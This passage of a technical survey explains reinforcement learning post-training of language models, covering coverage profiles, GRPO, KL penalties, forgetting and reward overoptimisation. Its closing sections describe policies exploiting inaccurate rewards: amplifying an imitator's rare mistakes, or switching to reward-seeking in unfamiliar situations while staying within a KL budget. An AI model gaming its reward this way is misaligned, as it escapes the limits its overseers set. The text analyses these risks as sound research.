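An imitator that is right 63% of the time per step has learned a good deal, yet more than 99.8% of its groups provide no training signal. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success. A group of 64 would be mixed about 0.6% of the time, but it uses four times as many samples, so the policy still makes around 10,000 attempts per success. Each success raises $p$ and makes the next more likely, so training can look stuck for a long time and then improve quickly. In the last row, the signal weakens again because the policy has little left to learn.

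### The coverage profile

In the example, a single number describes the starting policy. Real training sets contain many prompts, and a policy may be good on some and hopeless on others. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure for this case. The *coverage profile* of a model $\hat\pi$, relative to a policy $\pi$ whose behaviour we would like it to be able to produce, is

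$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The measure is the share of $\pi$'s responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely than $\pi$ to produce, so a lower value is better, despite its name. If $\pi$ always gives the one right answer, it is the share of prompts on which the model's chance of giving that answer is $1/N$ or less.

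This quantity governs how well *best-of-N* sampling works, in which a developer draws $N$ responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the right answer has a probability of $10/N$, then $N$ draws almost never miss it, but if its probability is $0.1/N$, they miss it about 90% of the time. Best-of-N therefore fails on roughly the prompts below the threshold. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that, with a number of samples proportional to $N$, the shortfall in reward relative to $\pi$ is of the same order as $\text{Cov}_N$.

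Cross-entropy, the loss that imitation minimises, can rank models differently from $\text{Cov}_N$. Suppose two models are given a set of prompts with one right response each. Model A gives the right response a probability of 0.1 on every prompt. Model B gives it 0.9 on 80% of the prompts and 0.0001 on the rest. Model B has the lower average loss, 1.93 against 2.30, and is far better on a single attempt. But with 100 samples per prompt, A solves nearly every prompt and B solves about 80%, because $\text{Cov}_{100}$ is 0 for A and 0.2 for B. In groups of 16 samples, A produces a mix of right and wrong responses 81% of the time on every prompt. B also does so 81% of the time on the prompts it already handles well, but only 0.16% of the time on those it needs to learn.

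The difference arises because the excess loss is the *mean* of a log ratio, while the coverage profile measures how much of the distribution lies in that ratio's tail. Chen and colleagues produced the effect in a small transformer that learned to find paths through graphs. The training data mixed two kinds of graph, with one kind underrepresented. The KL divergence from the data fell throughout training, but coverage peaked partway through and then worsened as the network got worse on the rarer kind. The last checkpoint predicted the data best but was a worse starting point for best-of-N than an earlier one. The researchers built this synthetic task to bring out the conflict, so the result doesn't show how often the conflict occurs in large language models.

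Usually next-token prediction does produce good coverage, and the explanation isn't obvious. A simple bound is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)},$$

where $\pi_D$ is the source of the training data. But the divergence over a whole response tends to grow with its length, so for long responses the bound says almost nothing. If the divergence is 5 and we want failures on at most 10% of prompts, the bound calls for about $e^{50}$ samples. The main theorem in the paper gives a better one. Ignoring constants, with high probability,

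$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\log N}+C_{\text{coarse}}(N).$$

Both terms measure the richness of the model class relative to the number of training examples. $C_{\text{fine}}$ counts small differences between models, while $C_{\text{coarse}}$ counts only differences in log-probability of order $\log N$. Neither depends explicitly on response length. Intuitively, a model that gives a demonstrated response $N$ times too little probability loses $\log N$ in log-likelihood on that example, and a model with many such losses can't have the best total likelihood.

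The theorem assumes that the class contains the data source and that training finds the exact optimum. Chen and colleagues also showed that ordinary single-pass gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length. Good coverage of the data helps only if the data contain good behaviour. If the original writers answer correctly 10% of the time, covering their work to within a factor of $N/10$ covers the right answers to within a factor of $N$.

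### Coverage can shrink during training

The results for best-of-N don't automatically apply to GRPO. Chen and colleagues write that the connection is less well understood, and that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unclear. Best-of-N draws every sample from one fixed model, whereas reward training changes the policy after each batch. The policy could therefore do better than its initial coverage suggests, by transferring what it learned on easy prompts to hard ones, but it could also lose good behaviour during training.

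Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that such losses can happen. They measure a policy by $\mathcal{C}_\pi$, the number of samples it needs on average to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts. This is 10 for model A above and about 2,000 for model B. They construct a problem with a single prompt and a starting policy with $\mathcal{C}_\pi\le 6$, so at least one response in six is optimal. REINFORCE still lowers the optimal response's probability until $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is exponentially large in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy, and then needs a proportionally large number of steps to raise it again. Expected reward rises the whole time. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the drop.

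A smaller example shows the mechanism. Suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) a probability of 5%, a decent response (reward 0.9) 60%, and a bad one (reward 0) 35%. The average reward is 0.59. By the earlier formula, the best response's logit rises by $0.05\times0.41=0.02$ and the decent one's by $0.6\times0.31=0.19$, because the decent response is much more common. After one step at a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.66, but the probability of the best response falls from 5.0% to 4.8%.

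This mechanism requires partial rewards. If every answer to a single prompt earns 0 or 1, the average reward equals the probability of a correct answer, so it can't rise while that probability falls. With many prompts and shared weights, progress on some prompts could still reduce coverage on others, which the theorem doesn't address. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in more complicated settings, but their construction doesn't show how common it is. In their example, a KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the early losses. To prevent collapse, they instead measure divergence from a recent copy of the policy and refresh that copy at intervals.

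### Could a better search make up for a poor start?

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO rely on chance to produce good behaviour. An algorithm could instead search for informative responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studied how much such a search could achieve. Its answer distinguishes between the number of responses that somebody has to score and the number that the model has to generate.

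Deliberate exploration can make the number of scored responses small even when the starting policy is poor. The number of generated responses is another matter. Let $C_{\text{cov}}$ be the largest factor by which the best KL-regularised policy raises the probability of any response over the starting policy. For any algorithm that reaches the model only by sampling from it, and that scores far fewer responses than exist, the number of samples is at least of order

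$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. (This holds in problems with enough dimensions.) The proof hides one good response among many. An algorithm can either draw from the starting policy until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples, or search blindly through the possible weight settings, which takes exponentially many.

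The lower bound is close to achievable. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many response pairs from the starting policy and requests scores only for pairs that differ in a direction it hasn't yet measured. It then fits a reward model and samples from a policy tilted towards high predicted reward, ignoring predictions in directions where it has little data. Its running time is polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$, so it is practical only with a good starting policy. These results apply to models in which only a final linear layer is trained. They suggest that a better algorithm can reduce the number of labels needed but, without further structure in the problem, can't remove the need for a reasonable starting policy.

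One such structure is the order of the tokens. If the best regularised policy can produce text one token at a time, an algorithm that explores step by step can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. In the 20-step task, a random policy falls short by a factor of $10^{20}$ on the whole sequence, but by a factor of only 10 at each step.

### Raising and lowering the starting probability

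Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of coverage, because the models differ in many other ways. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used models from Qwen, an open family made by Alibaba, and the task was to produce one particular line of film dialogue. An output containing the line earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty for extra text, and any other output earned 0. Before reward training, they made two versions of each model. They trained the "raised" version on supervised examples, 20% of which were the line and the rest other film quotes. They trained the "lowered" version to push the line's probability towards zero. The table gives the share of 10,000 outputs that contained the line, before and after reward training.

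| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The largest model started from zero and failed completely, while the smallest started at 8% and reached 92.5%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. This fits how often a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures, which is 44% of the time at a success rate of 3.52% but 7% at 0.48%. Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, but their table shows it rising twentyfold to 10%. If the table is right, the model may have been learning slowly.

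They repeated the experiment on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the "base" model in this test is a released instruct model. When they first raised its chance of a correct answer to 26.6%, reward training brought it to 85.9%. From the unmodified 3.9%, reward training reached only 10.2%, or about 13 correct answers out of 128 compared with 5 before. A similar starting rate had been enough for near-perfect success on the film line, so the starting rate alone doesn't determine the result. The length of the solution and the number of training steps probably matter too.

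The starting policy can shape the outcome even when the reward contains no information. When Clay and colleagues trained models on random rewards, a narrow set of maths prompts improved the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in earlier work, but a broad set of 10,000 prompts gave minimal gains on one benchmark and losses on another. For the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3, 100 maths prompts cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 86% to about 32% but barely affected general knowledge or instruction following, while the broad set lowered performance on all three.

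Their explanation is that common responses receive more of the random rewards, so narrow training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This can't happen through the average gradient, which is exactly zero when rewards are independent of responses, so the changes must come from sampling noise or from details of the algorithm such as clipping. The narrow sets also had far fewer prompts, each repeated far more often, so the effects of breadth and repetition are hard to separate.

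### Dense rewards, curricula and hints

If a policy almost never succeeds, developers can reward partial success. Suppose each right action in the 20-step task earns 0.05. A random policy gets two actions right on average, but the number varies between attempts, so nearly every group now contains attempts with different rewards to compare.

In theory, a better starting policy can greatly reduce the number of scored responses that training needs. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices per token. With a reward only at the end, the number of scored responses needed grows with $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the starting policy's probability of the correct response. If the policy is no better than chance, this number is of order $k^N$. No choice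 of baseline improves the worst case. If a checker can instead verify the response after each token, the number grows in proportion to $N$ and, at worst, to $k$. For the 20-step task, with 10 choices per step, this reduces the number from the order of $10^{20}$ to about 200, before other factors. In the paper's simulation, prompts with almost no initial chance of success stayed at zero under the final reward but improved under the token-level reward.

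Clay and colleagues tested dense rewards on both of their tasks. For the film line, they scored each output by its edit distance from the target, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8% with this reward, but only to 10.0% with the binary reward. For the AIME problem, a larger language model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The unmodified model rose from 3.9% to 92.2%.

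They conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the starting model, but their data don't fully support this. A model that is right 3.9% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts. When the measured starting success rate was zero, dense rewards never produced a success. (Zero out of 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, and zero out of 128 with one of up to about 2%.) The results show that dense rewards can make training work when the starting model rarely succeeds. Whether reward training can add abilities the model lacked entirely is a separate dispute.

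Dense rewards also have to be designed by someone who knows what progress looks like. The AIME milestones described the solution to that one problem. A response could earn 0.6 by completing all five milestones or by answering 118, a known near miss for the correct 117. The model with the lowered starting probability reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never gave the right answer. The edit-distance reward had a similar weakness because it gave almost as much for a near copy as for the exact line, and models that started from a high probability did worse with it than with the binary reward.

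A *curriculum* changes the tasks instead of the reward. For the imitator that chooses correctly at 63% of steps, a developer could supply the first 15 correct actions and let it attempt only the last five. It would succeed about 10% of the time, and 81% of groups would contain both successes and failures. As it improved, the developer would supply fewer actions. With a language model, the developer can start the model partway through a correct solution or train it on easier problems first.

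Hints raise the success rate on the full task. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two worked examples in front of a prompt with a probability that started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Combined with GRPO, the method beat GRPO alone in all ten combinations of two small instruct models and five puzzle tasks. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 22.3 points, with the largest on sorting words alphabetically. In Q, an obscure programming language used in finance, the share of problems solved rose from 5.0% to 26.3%. Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid Q code that didn't solve the problem.

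Examples seem to help by making early successes more common, which fits the higher rewards early in training, but this doesn't explain the results on every task. On one pattern-finding puzzle, examples lowered the untrained Qwen model's success rate from 4.7% to 2.0%, yet training with them still helped under GRPO. On a matrix task, they raised the untrained rate from 1.3% to 5.0%, but training with them cut the final score from 8.7% to 1.7% under RLOO, a relative of GRPO in which each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples have to match the structure of the task.

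### When an untrained value function damages a good policy

Even a policy with excellent coverage can get worse as soon as reward training begins. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the *value function* $V(s)$, the expected return from each state. Cloning trains only the policy, so reward training can begin with a competent policy and an untrained critic whose outputs are arbitrary.

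Bad predictions are not harmful in themselves. If the advantage is the full return minus $V(s_t)$, then $V$ is just a baseline, and even a random one leaves the average gradient unchanged. The trouble comes from a common shortcut. To reduce noise, PPO normally builds its advantages from one-step estimates,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

in which the critic's prediction for the next state stands in for rewards that haven't arrived yet. That prediction depends on the action just taken, so its errors don't cancel.

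Suppose the robot's gripper is above the block and the untrained critic happens to score this state at 0.3. It scores the state after a correct grip at 0.1 and the state after a fumble at 0.6. Neither step earns a reward. With $\gamma=1$, the advantage estimate is −0.2 for the correct grip and +0.3 for the fumble, so the update makes the arm more likely to fumble.

The usual method sums the $\delta$ terms from step $t$ onward with weights $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, where $l$ is the number of steps after $t$. With $\lambda=1$, the critic's predictions for later states cancel, leaving the full return minus $V(s_t)$. With $\lambda=0.95$, a reward 99 steps away gets a weight of about 0.6%, so updates to early actions in a long task depend almost entirely on the critic. A random policy has little skill to lose if the critic is inaccurate, but an imitator that succeeds 80% of the time could lose much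 of its skill before the critic becomes accurate, and every drop in its success rate leaves fewer successes to learn from.

The most direct remedy is *value-function warm-up*. Before updating the policy, developers freeze it, let it attempt the task, and train the critic on the returns it gets. The attempts should come from the policy itself because demonstrations mostly succeed. A critic trained on demonstrations would predict success almost everywhere, including in states that no demonstration contains, such as those with a displaced block.

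Other remedies reduce the critic's influence or give it a better start. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the bias but makes updates noisier. Using separate networks for the policy and the critic prevents the critic's large early errors from changing layers the policy uses. In RLHF, developers can start the critic from the reward model's weights, which already distinguish good text from bad.

GRPO and RLOO avoid the problem because they have no critic. But they can't credit some steps of an answer more than others, and they need repeated attempts from an identical starting point, which is hard to arrange with a physical robot arm.

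## Keeping the trained policy close to its starting point

An untrained critic can spoil a good starting policy. Reinforcement learning can also push the policy towards odd behaviour that scores well, or erase skills that the reward doesn't measure. The usual precaution is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

### The penalised objective and its solution

For a prompt $x$, a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a coefficient $\beta>0$, the objective becomes

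$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Developers often include the penalty in the reward by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for each sampled token. With $\beta=0.25$, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the reward by 0.35. A token whose probability has fallen raises the reward, but the expected total penalty is never negative.

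Writing the objective as a single sum shows what the best policy looks like:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a policy,

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum.

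Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta=0.25$. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}=54.6$. If the starting policy is correct 1% of the time, its odds rise from 1 to 99 to 54.6 to 99, a probability of 36%. If it is correct 20% of the time, its odds rise from 1 to 4 to 54.6 to 4, a probability of 93%. A policy that started at 1% and became always correct would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of $0.25\times\log 100=1.15$. Its net score would be −0.15, compared with 0.01 for the untrained policy and 0.11 for the optimal one.

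In theory, a smaller coefficient makes the starting point matter much less. At $\beta=0.05$ the odds rise by a factor of 485 million, so even an answer that starts with a one-in-a-million probability would reach 99.8%. But the formula gives the best policy under the penalty, and training may never find that policy if the right answer is almost never sampled. If $\pi_0$ gives an answer zero probability, so does $\pi_\beta$.

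The optimum also preserves the starting policy's mix of equally good answers. If the starting policy solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, and both methods earn full reward, the optimum keeps the three-to-one ratio. With $\beta=0$, a policy that always gives the same correct answer is just as good as one that keeps the mix.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued for a Bayesian interpretation in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022). The starting policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi_\beta$ is the posterior. In the example, the reward acts like evidence favouring correct answers by 54.6 to 1, which raises a 20% prior to about 93% but a 1% prior to only about 36%. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. DPO relies on the same formula, which is why its loss includes a reference model.

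### How demonstrations make the second stage cheaper

Staying near a good clone can also reduce the number of attempts reinforcement learning needs, because the search can largely skip behaviour that the clone is very unlikely to produce. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) quantifies this reduction for a method that clones $N$ demonstrations and then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone.

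Let $V$ be expected total reward, $\pi_E$ the expert and $\pi_{BC}$ the clone. Suppose the second stage finds a policy $\pi_{RL}$ that is within $\varepsilon_{RL}$ of the best penalised score. Then

$$V(\pi_{RL})\;\ge\;V(\pi_{RL})-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{RL}\|\pi_{BC})\;\ge\;V(\pi_E)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\|\pi_{BC})-\varepsilon_{RL}.$$

The first inequality holds because a penalty can't be negative, and the second because the best penalised policy scores at least as well as the expert. If the expert falls short of the best possible reward by $\varepsilon_E$, the trained policy falls short by at most $\varepsilon_E+\varepsilon_{RL}+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\|\pi_{BC})$. A more accurate clone therefore allows a larger $\beta$ for the same final error, and a larger $\beta$ makes the second stage easier.

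For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, the divergence of the expert from the clone is at most of order $SAT/N$, ignoring logarithms. The clone must not give any action zero probability, since one missing action could make the divergence infinite. In the tabular case, the method adds 1 to each action's count. If there are four possible actions and the expert closed the gripper on all eight visits to a state, the clone gives that action 9/12 and each of the others 1/12. The second stage needs about $T^5S^2A/(\beta\varepsilon)$ attempts for a final error of $\varepsilon$. With the largest safe $\beta$, which is of order $N\varepsilon/(SAT)$, the cost becomes

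$$\frac{T^6S^3A^2}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Ten times as many demonstrations cut the bound on the number of attempts to a tenth. The powers of $T$, $S$ and $A$ are too large for the formula to predict how many attempts a real task would need. The second stage also uses an algorithm that, unlike PPO or GRPO, deliberately tries poorly understood actions. A version for problems with linear features replaces the number of states and actions with the number of features.

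*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends the result to RLHF. When people compare pairs of the clone's own attempts, the second stage has the same bound, as long as there are enough demonstrations and comparisons.

The saving applies only to fairly good experts. The error bound includes any shortfall in the expert's performance, so the theorem does not guarantee that the trained policy will outperform a poor expert. If the expert is deterministic or already optimal, the demonstrations that the RLHF theorem requires are enough for imitation alone to reach an error of order $\varepsilon$, and reward training adds nothing. Reward training has a provable advantage when the expert is somewhat random and slightly suboptimal, because cloning then guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 0.1 for a target of 0.01.

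### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Reward training seems to cause little forgetting, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained on each task with both SFT and GRPO, using the same prompts. GRPO had a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

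A gentle training run may forget little only because it has learned little, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left scores on other tasks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The contrast was sharpest in maths, where small gains from SFT came with large losses on other tasks. On the chemistry task, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

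In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern with four Llama and Qwen instruct models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a number puzzle. They then tested it on the other two, on competition maths and on two safety benchmarks. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

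| Model and method | Countdown: gain / loss | MMLU: gain / loss | IFEval: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
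| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

Lowering the learning rate reduced the damage from SFT, but the model then scored lower on the target task, even with more training. Some of the drop in other abilities may not be due to lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, possibly because it had started to answer every request like a number puzzle. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little retraining can restore forgotten abilities.

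Both groups started from released instruct models, so the old skills included whatever earlier instruction and preference tuning had added. Their experiments don't show whether reward training would cause as little forgetting if it started from a base model.

### On-policy data and the explicit penalty

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own samples, can lower the probability of wrong answers, weights answers by their advantage, and may include a KL penalty. The two groups tried to find out which of these differences prevents forgetting.

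Chen, Razin and colleagues found that GRPO had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting at $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=0$, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, which they ran without an advantage estimate, usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of wrong answers on the chemistry task. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from the policy's correct samples behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, an offline method that lowers the probability of wrong answers written by another model, behaved like SFT. The methods that forgot little all trained on the policy's own samples.

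There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If we keep only the correct samples from a policy that is right with probability $p$, the filtered distribution has a KL divergence of $-\log p$ from the original policy, or 1.61 when $p$ is 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this is the smallest divergence possible for a distribution that is always correct. The filtered distribution is also the limit of $\pi_\beta$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. Under certain conditions, policy gradients converge to the closest correct policy without any explicit penalty.

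Those conditions are strict, because each update has to fit the kept samples almost exactly, and ordinary gradient steps don't. Under the earlier logit formula, the logit of a correct answer with a probability of 15% rises three times as much per step as that of a correct answer with a probability of 5%, so the ratio of their probabilities drifts away from three to one. The theorem explains why on-policy training tends to stay nearby, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run ends at the nearest solution.

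*Retaining by Doing* also reports a result that complicates the theory. In "Self-SFT", the starting model answers each prompt five times and then trains on its own correct answers. These answers come from the distribution that the theorem identifies as closest. Yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, and Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU. Repeated passes over a small, fixed sample probably made the model fit those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the data seems to matter as well as its source, though once per pass may be enough.

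### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that a single number, the divergence between the starting and trained policies on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. Their strongest evidence comes from a toy problem. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of digits and clothes, fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and then measured what it forgot about clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many solutions were equally good.

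The two directions of the KL divergence can give very different values for the same change in policy. For a picture of a 4, a well-trained starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of about 0.2. Reward training could leave these probabilities unchanged, but one SFT version labelled every even picture 0, which pushed the network towards certainty about that label. The *reverse* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, is large when the trained policy often does what the starting policy rarely did, and in this example it can't exceed $\log 5=1.61$. The *forward* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, is large when the trained policy rarely does what the starting policy often did. If the probability of each of the four unused labels falls to 0.0001, the forward divergence is about 5.8, and it keeps growing as they fall further.

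In this toy problem, a quadratic curve in the forward divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse divergence and between 34% and 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. SFT on correct labels constructed to be as close as possible to the starting network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reward training. In the language-model runs, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation.

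Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting in their own language-model runs, with a Pearson correlation of 0.52. A straight line would therefore explain a 0.27 share of the variation, though this isn't strictly comparable with the fit of a curve. GRPO moved Llama-3.2-1B by a forward divergence of 70.6 on Countdown with no loss on other tasks, whereas Self-SFT moved Qwen2.5-1.5B by 3.0 on MMLU with a loss of 14.0 points. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise, but a gap this large suggests that the same divergence can go with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

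They also used a simulation to examine why SFT can forget more than penalised reward training, when the two objectives might suggest the opposite. SFT minimises the divergence of a target policy from the trained one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi)$, which penalises leaving any part of the target uncovered. Penalised reward training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)$, which lets a policy settle on one part and ignore the rest. The simulation represented the target as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the starting policy was a single curve, SFT preserved more old behaviour, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve while reward training lost 0.70. When the starting policy already had two curves, reward training preserved more. It moved the spare curve towards the new task and left the other mostly in place, whereas SFT lost 0.12 of the old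 overlap. But reward training also forgot if the spare curve started far from the target. This suggests that its advantage depends on the starting policy having something close to the new behaviour.

Another kind of forgetting can occur in games and robotics, because a policy's actions determine which states it visits and so what it practises. Suppose a robot arm trained by imitation can place a block well but often drops it on the way to the tray. Early reward training then mostly changes how the arm carries the block, and the same weight updates can ruin its placing skill before it can practise placing. Wołczyk and colleagues described this problem in 2024 in agents for the games NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, and found that standard methods for retaining old skills reduced it.

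### When the reward is wrong

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps preserve skills that the reward ignores, and it also offers protection when the reward is inaccurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising an inaccurate reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They created a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the starting policy's behaviour, then trained policies on the proxy. They measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence from the starting policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarise the result in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) as a roughly quadratic curve, in which real reward eventually falls as the policy moves further away.

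Cohen and colleagues argue that even a tight penalty may not keep a policy within the region where the proxy is reliable. The penalty measures the policy's distance from an imitator of the people whose behaviour we trust, and a policy can stay close to the imitator while behaving differently from those people.

The simplest counterexample uses two coins. One stands for a trusted person and never lands heads. The other stands for the imitator and lands heads with a small probability, say 0.5%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is $-\log 0.995$, or about 0.005, so the imitator seems very close to the person. If the trained policy is identical to the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does something the person never does. If heads means throwing the block across the room, a penalty for diverging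 from the imitator can't rule that out, however large the penalty is.

Cloning has this weakness because it reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\|\text{imitator})$, which heavily penalises missing something the person does but barely penalises giving a little probability to things the person would never do. The guarantee in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* needed only this direction, but it also assumed that the reward was right, or that comparisons could identify it well enough. If the reward is wrong, training can find the imitator's rare mistakes and amplify them.

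### Unfamiliar situations

A more careful imitator might not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues studied an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person it imitates behaves. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and updates the weights as it observes the person.

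Suppose something happens for the first time, such as a fire alarm during the block task. For every hypothesis about the operator, there is another that makes identical predictions until the first fire alarm and then predicts behaviour that maximises the robot's reward. No alarm has sounded before, so both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The altered hypothesis has a longer program, because it must also describe the alarm, the reward and a search for the best actions. If the extra length is $\Delta$ bits, the altered hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

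The reward-trained policy can exploit that weight by switching to almost optimal reward-seeking after the alarm, for a total divergence of at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ were 20, this bound would be about 13.9 natural-log units, or *nats*. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the task, and it applies even if the operator would never seek reward that way.

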